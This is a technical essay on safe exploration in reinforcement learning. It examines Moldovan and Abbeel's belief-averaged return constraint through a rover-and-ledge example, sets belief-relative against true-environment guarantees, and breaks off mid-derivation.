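# Return Guarantees in Safe Exploration: Safety Under the Agent's Belief and Safety in the Real Environment

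## Exploration, traps and beliefs about an unknown environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Safe exploration is the part of the field that studies how an agent can learn about unfamiliar surroundings without wrecking itself. One way to keep the agent safe is to let it explore only where it can still return, with high probability, to a place known to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) formalize this requirement in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Because the agent does not know its surroundings in advance, they average the probability of return over the agent's beliefs. How closely that average matches the probability of return in the real environment depends on how accurate the beliefs are.

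### A rover above a ledge

A rover on a Martian plateau might come to the top of a ledge that is easy to drive down. There may be a ramp back up somewhere along the foot of the ledge, but the rover's cameras cannot show from the top whether there is one.

Real rovers face the same asymmetry. In a simulation based on the Mars Science Laboratory (NASA's Curiosity rover), Moldovan and Abbeel allowed descents of up to 45 degrees and climbs of up to 5 degrees, because the rover would stay upright on steep ground but would slip on any steeper climb. Operators on Earth also can't steer the rover in real time. Moldovan and Abbeel put the signal delay at 16.6 minutes and estimated that the rover, at top speed, could travel about 20 metres before new instructions arrived.

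The standard model of such a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. We can model the ledge with two states, plateau and floor, and three actions: stay, descend and climb. Descending from the plateau leads to the floor with probability 1. Climbing from the floor leads to the plateau with probability 1 if there is a ramp and 0 if there is none. This gives two possible MDPs that differ only in the probability that climbing succeeds. The rover is in one of them, which we call the true environment, M*.

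A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The rover must be able to return to its home state, the plateau. A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which no policy leads home. The floor is a trap unless there is a ramp, but it may look the same from above either way.

Some papers define traps by lost reward instead. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which the agent's loss relative to the best policy grows in proportion to time. Under this definition, a floor with no ramp but many interesting rocks might not be a trap, even though the rover could never return from it.

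### Why exploration methods assume a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The ramp makes the ledge example ergodic.

"Ergodic" has other meanings, which cause confusion in this literature. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses "communicating" for roughly the property just described, and keeps "ergodic" for MDPs in which every policy eventually reaches every state. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether the average reward over many parallel runs equals the average along a single endless run. Moldovan and Abbeel's sense is the relevant one for return guarantees.

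Exploration algorithms assume ergodicity because it means the agent can try something unfamiliar and still get back. Many of them add a bonus for the unfamiliar. R-MAX, a well-known example, assigns the largest reward in the MDP to every transition that the agent does not yet know well. At the ledge, this bonus sends the rover straight down, which only wastes some driving if there is a ramp back up.

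Jaksch and colleagues turned that reasoning into a bound. They define the diameter D of an MDP by taking, for each pair of states, the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one to the other, and then picking the worst pair. An exploring agent may blunder into a bad region, but it needs at most about D steps to get out. Their algorithm's regret, meaning the reward it misses compared with the best policy, therefore grows no faster than

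$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T}$$

after T steps, up to constants and logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Now remove the ramp. The average time from floor to plateau becomes infinite, D becomes infinite with it, and the bound promises nothing. Theorists still work under this assumption, as the title of *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) makes plain.

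Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, tried to drop the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, which they say is "rarely verified in practice". Their algorithm handles states that the agent can never reach, such as a speed that a simulated car cannot physically attain at a given point on a hill. But they still assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach.

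A machine that can break clearly violates the assumption, since a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a crawling robot stuck in earthquake rubble. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory still treats errors as recoverable. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

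*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about how badly a thorough explorer fares without the assumption. The theorem concerns agents whose performance is certain to approach the optimum in every computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because something it has not tried lately might turn out better. Every event, including the agent's own destruction, therefore either happens or eventually moves permanently out of the agent's reach. The proof requires that near-maximal reward never continue forever in the true environment, since an agent receiving it could stop exploring. The paper also notes that its definition of optimality compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, so an agent caught in a trap where its actions no longer matter counts as behaving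 optimally.

Caution alone does not solve the problem either. Kosoy's argument uses two environments. In one, action *a* earns reward forever and action *b* leads into a trap; in the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent with no prior information cannot tell the environments apart before it acts, so either first action is wrong in one of them. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and their remedy is a mentor whom the agent can ask. At the ledge, the rover that never descends is safe in both MDPs, but if there is a ramp, it needlessly gives up everything on the floor. To do better, it needs information about ramps before it drives.

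### Belief, and one update

In the Bayesian approach that information takes the form of a belief: a probability distribution over the MDPs that the agent might be in. The belief before any data is the prior. The belief after the data is the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, write the rule for this setting as

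$$P(M \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\text{data} \mid M)\,P(M),$$

so each candidate MDP gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what the agent saw.

Suppose that seven out of eight ledges in earlier surveys had a ramp, and that the rover's prior for a ramp is accordingly 0.875. A photograph from orbit then arrives and shows a pale streak on the cliff. Ledges with a ramp show such a streak 70% of the time; ledges without one show it 10% of the time, when a vein of bright rock happens to look the same. The posterior is

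$$P(\text{ramp} \mid \text{streak}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.875}{0.7 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.125} = \frac{0.6125}{0.625} = 0.98.$$

In whole numbers, the same calculation starts with 80 ledges, 70 of which have a ramp. The streak appears on 49 of those 70 and on 1 of the 10 without a ramp, so 49 of the 50 ledges with a streak have a ramp.

A realistic belief covers infinitely many MDPs, because each transition probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Dearden and colleagues keep this manageable by treating the agent's beliefs about each state-action pair as independent of its beliefs about the others. Under suitable priors, updating the belief then only requires counting how often each outcome has occurred. This independence is a problem for safety, because a rover with such a belief could learn about the floor only by driving onto it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore want beliefs that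 link neighbouring places, so that the agent can make an informed guess about ground it has not visited. The streak in the photograph is useful only because the belief connects streaks with ramps.

### Not knowing the environment, and bad luck in a known one

In a slightly different example, the rover has seen the ramp, so it is certain that the ramp exists, but the ramp is sandy. The rover has a 2% chance of getting stuck permanently on each climb, and it cannot use the data to predict which climbs will fail. The chance of return from one trip is again 98%.

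On the sandy ramp, each of fifty climbs succeeds independently with probability 0.98, so the rover survives them all with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At the original ledge, the only uncertainty is whether a ramp exists, and that was settled before the rover arrived. The rover returns from all fifty trips if the ramp exists and never returns from the first if it doesn't, so its chance of surviving all fifty is still 98%. A sharper photograph could move that probability close to 0 or 1, but it would not make the sandy ramp any safer.

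In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, with a 1% risk per trip that somebody destroys it, or a longer route with no risk. The short route averages about 89 points a trip, compared with 80 for the longer one, but a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed. The robot would face the same danger even if it knew every probability in its MDP exactly.

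Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) criticizes the use of each word for several different mathematical quantities. The criticism is fair, because the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. A more detailed survey of the sand might show that part of what looks like chance is something the rover could have found out. The distinction is clear enough here, though, because there are only two candidate MDPs and the ramp either works or does not.

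A prediction made under a belief blurs it. The probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s, which the textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the posterior predictive, is

$$P(s' \mid s, b, a) = \int b(\theta)\,\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a; \theta)\,d\theta,$$

where θ stands for one candidate set of transition probabilities, 𝒯 for the chance of the move if θ is correct, and b for the belief. For a rover that is 98% sure of a ramp and knows that any ramp there would be sandy, the integral is just 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. Nothing in the 96% shows how much of the missing 4% is sand and how much is ignorance.

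### When the belief does not fit the world

The arithmetic in the update above was correct, but that doesn't make its result trustworthy. As Bickford Smith and colleagues write, the fact that an action is optimal under a belief "says nothing at all about how well our beliefs match reality".

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. A calibrated rover that gives a 98% chance of return on many occasions returns on about 98% of them. Suppose the old surveys came from a region rich in ramps, but only half the ledges where the rover now works have one. The streak is as informative as before. Of 80 ledges, 40 have a ramp, and 28 of those show a streak; of the other 40, four do. The true frequency of ramps among ledges with a streak is therefore 28 out of 32, or 87.5%, but the rover still computes 98%. It would fail to return about six times as often as it expects. No single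 descent would reveal the error, because finding no ramp is possible under either figure. Detecting it takes many descents, and a rover that drives into a trap cannot make any more.

Misspecification is a deeper problem, in which the belief does not include the true environment among its possibilities. Suppose there is a ramp, but the floor in front of it is a thin crust over dust, and the rover sinks before reaching it. (Soft ground trapped both of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, Spirit permanently.) The belief contains one MDP with a ramp and one without, and the floor holds in both. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a possibility with prior zero keeps posterior zero whatever the rover observes. More data can improve a poor estimate of how common ramps are, but somebody has to add the crust to the model before the rover can learn about it. Dearden and colleagues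 mention in a parenthesis the underlying assumption that the sets of possible states, actions and rewards are fixed in advance.

At the edge of the plateau, the rover's planner computes a 98% chance of return, which meets the operators' 98% requirement, so the rover may go. But the ground below is already fixed. If the belief covers the right possibilities, the chance of return in M* is either 1 or 0, and if there is a crust it is 0 whether or not there is a ramp. The planner's 98% is therefore the total probability that the belief assigns to environments from which the rover can return.

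## The return constraint and what it averages over

Moldovan and Abbeel turn the operators' requirement into an inequality that a planner can check before the rover moves. It involves two policies: an exploration policy π_o, which the rover follows until the recall, and a return policy π_r, which it follows afterwards. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is some return policy π_r for which

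$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{S_T\mid P,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \mid S_T, P, \pi_r)\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Here δ is the permitted probability of failing to return. Moldovan and Abbeel use δ for the required probability of returning, so their "safety level" of 0.98 corresponds to δ = 0.02 here.

### Reading the inequality

In the inequality, T is the recall time and S_T is the rover's state at that time. The term in square brackets is the probability that the rover, starting from S_T and following π_r, reaches its home state s₀ at least once when the transition probabilities are P. The inner expectation averages this probability over the possible values of S_T, since both the rover's route and T depend on chance. The outer expectation averages over the belief β, because P is unknown.

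Suppose the exploration policy at the ledge is "descend, then stay" and the return policy is "climb". With a belief of 0.98 that there is a ramp, the left-hand side of the constraint is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. This ignores the small chance that the recall comes before the rover has left the plateau.

The inequality sets no deadline, so a return that takes a million steps counts in full. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant in which the rover must get home within a fixed number of steps.

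The constraint requires a single return policy, π_r, that does well enough on average over the belief. The planner has to pick this policy without knowing which MDP the rover is in.

How well a single policy can do depends on what it may remember. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes stationary policies, which choose an action from the present state alone, from history-dependent ones, which can also use everything that happened before. Moldovan and Abbeel write a policy as a probability for each action in each state, which makes it stationary. Suppose there are two ramps, one sound and one sandy, and the rover does not know which is which. The sound ramp always works. Each attempt on the sandy one buries the rover 10% of the time, and otherwise the rover slides back to the floor. A rover with a memory tries one ramp and, if it slides back, takes the other,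 so it fails 5% of the time. A stationary policy cannot distinguish the second attempt from the first. The best it can do is toss a fair coin each time, and it fails about 9% of the time. Leaving out memory therefore makes the constraint stricter than necessary, which errs on the side of safety.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel consider three definitions that look more natural than theirs, and reject each with a small MDP.

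A planner can't guarantee the rover's safety by removing a fixed list of dangerous states and actions, because the danger can depend on how often the policy takes a risk. In the paper's counterexample, action *a* takes the agent from home, S, to a state B with probability 0.8 and into a trap, E, with probability 0.2. From B the agent can go home, shuttle harmlessly to a neighbouring state and back, or take action *c*, which leaves it at B with probability 0.9 and sends it into the trap with probability 0.1. An agent that goes to B and shuttles takes one risk and can still get home with probability 0.8. An agent that repeats *c* forever will end up in the trap. Both agents use action *a* and state B, so neither *a* nor B belongs on a list of safe things or a list of unsafe ones.

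This objection assumes that actions have random outcomes. If every action always has the same result, repeating one that was harmless the first time adds no danger, and a list can work. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses such a list, and adds a state only if the agent can reach it safely and return from it to the states already on the list. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that methods of this family assume deterministic transitions. Moldovan and Abbeel had themselves accepted lists for some purposes in their 2011 workshop version, where they wrote that experienced pilots can specify the ranges of pitch, roll and speed within which a robot helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down.

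Another definition allows a different return policy for each possible MDP. It requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ under the belief, the rover is in an MDP where some policy leads home for certain:

$$\Pr_{P\sim\beta}\Big(\text{for some } \pi_r,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{S_T\mid P,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \mid S_T, P, \pi_r)\big]=1\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The only real change is that π_r is now chosen inside the average over the belief, separately for each MDP. In the counterexample, the agent goes from S to B, and the belief gives probability 0.5 to an MDP where the way back is through U and 0.5 to one where it is through L. A return policy exists in both, so the condition above holds with probability 1. But an agent at B does not know which policy it needs. If a wrong choice is final, it gets home with probability 0.5 whatever it does, and the original inequality correctly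 gives this value.

The remaining candidate replaces the belief with a single average MDP, in which each transition probability is its mean under the belief. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example of two equally likely MDPs in which repeating the only action is unsafe, although it is safe in their average.

The ledge shows why this happens. If the rover's belief in a ramp is 0.98, each climb in the average MDP succeeds with probability 0.98. A rover that fails is still on the floor and can try again, so in the average MDP it eventually gets home with probability 1. The same would be true with a belief of 0.5 or 0.01. The average MDP treats the ramp's existence as a new random draw on each attempt. In reality it is a fixed fact that the rover doesn't know, and if there is no ramp, every climb will fail.

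### Two ledges with the same score

The original inequality avoids all three mistakes, but it still reduces everything to one number. If r(M) is the probability of return in a particular MDP M, with both policies fixed, then the left-hand side is

$$\sum_{M} \beta(M)\, r(M)$$

when the belief covers finitely many MDPs. Different beliefs can produce the same sum.

If 98% of possible ledges have a ramp that always works and 2% have none, the sum is 0.98, as before. The sandy ramp has only one possible MDP, with r(M) = 0.98, so its sum is also 0.98. A planner that requires at least 0.98 accepts both descents. At the sandy ramp, 0.98 is the actual probability of return. At the other ledge, the actual probability is 1 or 0, so no MDP that the rover considers possible has a return probability of 0.98.

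Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, name the two ways of scoring a policy here. The "prior" value is the average over environments, weighted by the belief. The "universal" value is the probability of success in the worst environment. Both ledges have a prior value of 0.98, but the universal value is 0.98 for the sandy ramp and 0 for the other ledge.

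They also prove that, with finitely many environments that each have positive prior probability, a policy succeeds with average probability 1 exactly when it succeeds with probability 1 in every environment. The choice between the two values therefore matters only if the operator permits some failure. Moldovan and Abbeel permit it because most machines always have a tiny chance of being broken by an unlucky sequence of events, so requiring certainty would rule out nearly everything.

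How much the gap matters depends partly on how many rovers an agency sends. If its belief is calibrated, an agency that sends a thousand rovers to a thousand separate ledges would lose about twenty in either case, but an agency with one rover can't rely on that average. Moldovan's doctoral thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argues similarly that expected reward is a poor objective when an agent cannot restart and everything depends on a single run, because the law of large numbers does not apply. This argument applies only partly to the return constraint, since the average of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is a probability, which is meaningful even for a single trip. However, that probability describes the rover's belief, so it changes when the belief changes, even though the ledge does not.

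### A trap that comes after the recall

The constraint also averages over the recall time T. Because T is random in the formula, a high probability of return at some times can make up for a low probability at others. This is weaker than Moldovan and Abbeel's informal description, in which the agent can get home if exploration stops "at any time T", which sounds like a guarantee for every moment.

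For convenience, they assume that the recall time is exponentially distributed with parameter 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. In discrete time, this means the recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ, if it has not come already. The probability that the rover is still exploring after t steps is γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the value used in their grid-world experiments, the recall comes after about 100 steps on average.

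Now consider an exploration policy that is perfectly safe for 499 steps and then, at step 500, drives into a trap with certainty. The rover fails to return only if the recall comes at step 500 or later, which has probability

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066.$$

The policy scores about 0.993, so it passes a requirement of 0.98. Any policy that leads to certain doom at step 390 or later also passes. With γ = 0.999, the value in the Mars simulation, that threshold moves to step 3,911.

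The agent that keeps repeating action *c* shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It eventually falls into the trap whatever the value of γ, but γ changes its score. With γ = 0.99 it scores only about 0.08, because the recall usually comes after it has fallen in. With γ = 0.5 the recall comes after one step on average, and the same policy scores about 0.86, enough to pass at the level of 0.8.

If the recall really does come at such times, it is reasonable to give little weight to danger at step 500, because the rover will almost certainly have stopped by step 400. But γ also determines how far ahead the agent plans in the exploration objective, and Moldovan and Abbeel chose the exponential form for convenience rather than from any data on when operators recall rovers. If the mission overruns, the score of 0.993 no longer applies, because it assumes an earlier recall.

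Their algorithm does offer some protection, because it replans after every step. A plan that is certain to end in a trap 500 steps ahead is acceptable today. After 111 steps, the trap is 389 steps away, the same plan scores just under the required 0.98, and the planner has to find another. Replanning therefore keeps postponing a certain trap, as long as the planner can predict it. The planner could get a firmer guarantee by applying the inequality separately at each step, since Moldovan and Abbeel allow a fixed recall time and any number of constraints at once, but they do not test this version.

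### A home that moves

Replanning at every step creates a different problem. In the definition, s₀ is a fixed home state, and *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* likewise describes the method as ensuring that there is always a policy that returns to the start. The published algorithm does less, because the first line of its loop sets s₀ to the current state. The rest of the loop then uses s₀ as both the state to plan from and the state the rover must return to, so the home state moves with the rover. After one step down the slope, the planner only has to ensure that the rover can get back to its new position.

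This is probably deliberate, because the 2011 workshop version defines safety one move at a time. Moldovan and Abbeel call a move from state s to state s′ safe if, given the part of the map the agent already knows, some policy returns it from s′ to s with probability 1, even by a long detour. Because the required probability is 1, the home state can change with each move without harm. If the agent can certainly get from each state back to the one before, it can certainly get back to the start, and it never leaves the region in which every state is reachable from every other.

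The 2012 paper keeps the moving home but allows the required probability of return to be below 1, so small risks accumulate. Suppose the rover goes down a series of 50 ledges, and the climb back up each one fails with probability at most 0.02. The constraint doesn't quite guarantee this bound, because it averages over the recall time. If the failures are independent and each has probability exactly 0.02, the rover gets all the way back with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, the same as for fifty climbs of the sandy ramp.

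Without independence, the probability that at least one link fails can be as high as the sum of the separate probabilities, which here is 50 × 0.02 = 1. For example, suppose the rover knows that exactly one of the 50 ledges has no ramp, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that it will learn nothing about the ramps on its way down. Each ledge has a ramp with probability 0.98, so every descent passes, but the rover is certain not to get back to the top. At the other extreme, if the ramps all depend on the same geology and are either all there or all missing, the probability of a full return is still 0.98.

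So the same 50 approvals are compatible with any probability of return from 0 to 0.98. Moldovan and Abbeel's method relies on beliefs that link neighbouring places, so independence is a poor assumption here.

Most of a rover's steps cross ground that it can easily cross again, and these add nothing to the sum. A rover that only needs somewhere safe to wait may not have to get back to the lander. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method from 2025 that ensures the agent can always return to a safe state, which need not be where it started. But a rover that has to bring rock samples back to the lander needs every link in the chain to succeed. One remedy is to keep s₀ fixed at the lander. Another is to divide the permitted failure probability among the links. If each of the 50 links fails with probability at most 0.0004, the sum is at most 0.02, and the rover gets back with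 probability at least 0.98, whether or not the links are independent.

### The penalty that makes the constraint computable

Deciding whether any policy satisfies the inequality is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on the left-hand side and require that bound to be at least 1 − δ.

In an MDP with known probabilities, the value of a state is the average value of the states that may follow it, so a planner can start at home and work backwards. This fails when the MDP is unknown. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024), which also scores one policy by its average over several possible models, notes that the value function then no longer gives the value of being in a state. At the ledge, a rover that has just failed to climb is on the same floor as before, but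 its prospects are much worse because the failure shows that there is no ramp.

The difficulty lies in the average of a product. Let P be the unknown probability of moving to some next state, p its mean under the belief, and V the probability of getting home from that next state, which is also unknown. Then

$$E_\beta[P\,V] \;=\; p\,E_\beta[V] \;+\; E_\beta\big[(P-p)\,V\big].$$

The first term on the right is what a planner gets from the average MDP. The second is the covariance of P and V, which the average MDP leaves out. If there is no ramp, a climb always leaves the rover on the floor, and it can't return from there. The covariance is negative, so ignoring it makes the climb look too good.

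The planner cannot easily compute the covariance, but it can bound it, because V is a probability and lies between 0 and 1. When P is above its mean, (P − p)V is at least 0. When P is below its mean, (P − p)V is at least P − p. Adding up over the possible next states s′ gives a penalty for each action a in each state s:

$$\sigma_{s,a} \;=\; \sum_{s'} E_\beta\big[\min(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-p_{s,a,s'})\big].$$

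Theorem 2 of the paper states that if the planner works in the average MDP and adds this negative number to the reward at every step, the result is never higher than the true average over the belief. (The conference proceedings print "max" instead of "min" in the theorem, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The algorithm on the preceding page of Moldovan and Abbeel has "min".)

The planner first finds the return policy with the highest penalized chance of reaching home from each state. It then finds the exploration policy with the greatest exploration reward among those whose penalized score is at least 1 − δ. Linear programming can solve both problems.

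At the ledge, P for the move to the plateau is either 1 or 0. If the rover believes in a ramp with probability p, the penalty for one attempt to climb is −2p(1 − p). With p = 0.98, this is about −0.039. In the average MDP the rover needs 1/0.98, or about 1.02, attempts to get home, so the total penalty is 0.04 and the bound is 0.96. In general the bound is 1 − 2(1 − p), which doubles the probability of failure:

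| Belief in a ramp | True average over the belief | Average MDP, no penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid world, where the agent makes a move with an 80% chance of return only if the required level is 0.6 or lower.

The penalty also separates the two ledges, which get the same score under the definition. At the sandy ramp the rover knows the probabilities, so P always equals its mean, σ is 0 and the score stays at 0.98. With a requirement of 98%, the planner sends the rover down to the sandy ramp and keeps it away from the ledge that may have no ramp. This stricter treatment of ignorance than of bad luck is a side effect of how Moldovan and Abbeel bound the covariance.

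However, σ is an average over β, so it is only as accurate as the belief. If the rover is certain that there is a ramp, σ is 0 and the bound is 1, whether or not the ramp exists. σ also doesn't reflect any uncertainty that the belief leaves out. As *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* observes, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent already knows how the visible features of the terrain determine its movements. Their grid-world agent is unsure how high the unseen squares are, but it is certain that it can climb one level and not two.

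An error in the prior can also be much larger than the penalty's margin. The rover with the outdated survey assigns probability 0.98 to a ramp where the true frequency is 87.5%. The penalty lowers its score to 0.96, which still meets a 95% requirement. A rover with the correct belief would have computed a bound of 0.75 and stayed on the plateau.

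## What can be proved about the true environment

A rover can satisfy the return constraint and still drive into a trap, because the constraint only limits an average over its belief. Limiting the chance of failure in the true environment, M*, takes a further assumption, either about where environments come from or about how much weight the belief gives to M*. Let f(M) be the probability of failing to return in an MDP M, so that f(M) = 1 − r(M). The constraint then becomes

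$$\sum_M \beta(M)\, f(M) \;\le\; \delta.$$

### What is random in each guarantee

Of the 80 ledges in the old survey, 70 have a ramp. The rover descends if the photograph shows a streak. If there is no streak, the posterior probability of a ramp is only 0.7, so the rover stays on the plateau. It descends at the 50 ledges with a streak and is lost at the one that has no ramp.

The rover is lost in one of 50 descents, or 2%, which is the figure in the belief-relative guarantee. But only ten of the ledges have no ramp, and it is lost at one of those, or 10%. The rover follows the same rule in both calculations, but the 2% is its loss rate across ledges that give the same photograph, while the 10% is its loss rate across possible photographs of a ledge with no ramp.

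To state this formally, let D be the data that the rover has when it chooses its policies, and let f(M, D) be the probability that those policies fail to bring it home in M. The belief-relative guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\beta(\cdot\mid D)}\big[f(M,D)\big]\;\le\;\delta \quad\text{for the data } D \text{ actually observed.}$$

A true-environment guarantee is

$$\Pr_{D\sim M}\big(f(M,D)\le\varepsilon\big)\;\ge\;1-\eta \quad\text{for every } M \text{ in a stated class } \mathcal{M}.$$

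The second statement holds whichever member of the class is the true environment M*. It allows for misleading data through η and for chance failures during the return through ε. In the ledge example, the class has two members, ε is 0 and η is 0.1. Statisticians call the first kind of guarantee Bayesian and the second kind frequentist.

The two behave differently when ramps are rarer than the rover thinks. Suppose it keeps to its rule of descending whenever it sees a streak:

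| Ledges with a ramp | Descents | Rovers lost | Share of descents lost | Share lost at ledges without a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 80 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 40 of 80 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 20 of 80 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10% |

The last column stays the same because it doesn't depend on how common ramps are. It does depend on how often a ledge without a ramp shows a streak, so it would be wrong if veins of bright rock were more common than the rover assumes. A frequentist guarantee doesn't need a prior, but it still needs a correct model of how each environment produces data.

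Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) treat both kinds of guarantee in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, for agents that must learn a policy from limited data. In their Bayesian version, the transition probabilities are random and the posterior is their distribution. In both versions, they build a set of plausible transition probabilities and plan for the worst member. This set is usually larger without a prior. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) finds that, with an informative prior, sets built from a posterior can be much less conservative than those built from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard frequentist bound.

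### If environments really come from the prior

The belief-relative guarantee does become a fact about the world if the prior describes how environments actually arise. Suppose each environment is a random draw from the prior, the data come from that environment, and the rover computes its posterior exactly. It never accepts a plan whose posterior probability of failure exceeds δ, and staying at home counts as no failure. Then

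$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(M,D)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(M,D)\mid D\big]\Big]\;\le\;\delta.$$

The equality holds because an overall average equals the average of the conditional averages. The inequality holds because the inner average is at most δ for all possible data. At the 80 ledges, the overall failure rate is 1 in 80, or 1.25%, which is below 2% because the rover stays at home at 30 of them.

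The proof allows the rover to choose its policies after seeing the data, however it likes. It could compare a million plans and pick the one that looks best. This selection doesn't weaken the guarantee, although in ordinary statistics it would make the chosen plan look better than it is. The posterior already takes all of D into account, and each plan's posterior failure probability is fixed once D is given. The rover may also use the data to decide when to stop observing and start driving. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) states a guarantee of this form for an agent that chooses when to stop collecting observations and give an answer: the posterior probability that its answer is good enough must average at least 1 − δ over the histories at which it stops.

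None of this limits the failure probability in one fixed environment. At the ledge with a streak and no ramp, the rover is certain to be lost, and the 1.25% average includes that loss.

### How much of the belief can lie on bad environments

An average also says something about how the belief spreads its weight. If environments in which return fails at least 10% of the time held more than 20% of the belief, they alone would contribute more than 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the sum, and the plan would break a limit of δ = 0.02. The general form is Markov's inequality:

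$$\beta\big(\{M: f(M)\ge\varepsilon\}\big)\;\le\;\delta/\varepsilon.$$

With δ = 0.02, the belief can place up to 20% of its weight on environments where return fails at least 10% of the time, up to 4% on environments where it fails at least half the time, and up to 2% on environments where it always fails. Each of these limits can be reached. For example, a belief with 20% of its weight on environments where return fails exactly 10% of the time, and 80% on perfectly safe ones, just meets the constraint. An operator who reads "98%" as near-certainty that the environment is safe could therefore overlook a 20% probability, under the agent's belief, that it is not.

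The percentile criterion used by Behzadian and colleagues directly controls how much of the belief lies on environments where the policy does badly. It looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed performance y, where the posterior probability of performing at least that well must be 1 − δ or more. An operator who wants 95% of the belief to lie on environments with less than a 10% chance of failure could use this criterion or tighten the limit on the average failure probability to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The percentile criterion does not limit how bad the remaining 5% can be. If those environments are all certain traps, and return fails nearly 10% of the time in all the others, the average failure probability is about 14.5%.

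### The weight of the truth

Markov's inequality still describes only the belief. To reach M*, suppose that it is one of the candidates and that its posterior weight is w. Its own term in the sum, w f(M*), cannot exceed the whole sum, so

$$f(M^*)\;\le\;\delta/w.$$

With δ = 0.01 and w = 0.2, the true probability of failure is at most 5%. With w = 0.001 the bound is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is informative only if the true environment has more weight than δ. If an environment has less weight than δ, return can be certain to fail in it without affecting the planner's decision. At the ledge with a streak, "no ramp" has weight 0.02 and δ is 0.02, so the bound is 1, and return is certain to fail if there is no ramp.

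The rover knows the weight of every candidate but not which candidate is M*, so it does not know w. It needs a lower bound on w that holds whichever candidate is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that provides one. If M* has prior weight w₀, then with probability at least 1 − η its posterior weight never falls below ηw₀, however long the agent collects data.

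The proof follows the reciprocal of the weight, 1/w_t, from one observation to the next. Let P_M(z) be the probability that M gives to the next observation z, given everything so far, and P*(z) the probability that M* gives to it. Bayes' rule divides the weight of the truth by the belief's average probability for z and multiplies it by P*(z). Since the observation really comes from M*, the expected reciprocal after one more observation is

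$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right]=\sum_{z:\,P^*(z)>0} P^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_M \beta_t(M)\,P_M(z)}{w_t\,P^*(z)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_t}\sum_M \beta_t(M)\sum_z P_M(z)\;=\;\frac{1}{w_t}.$$

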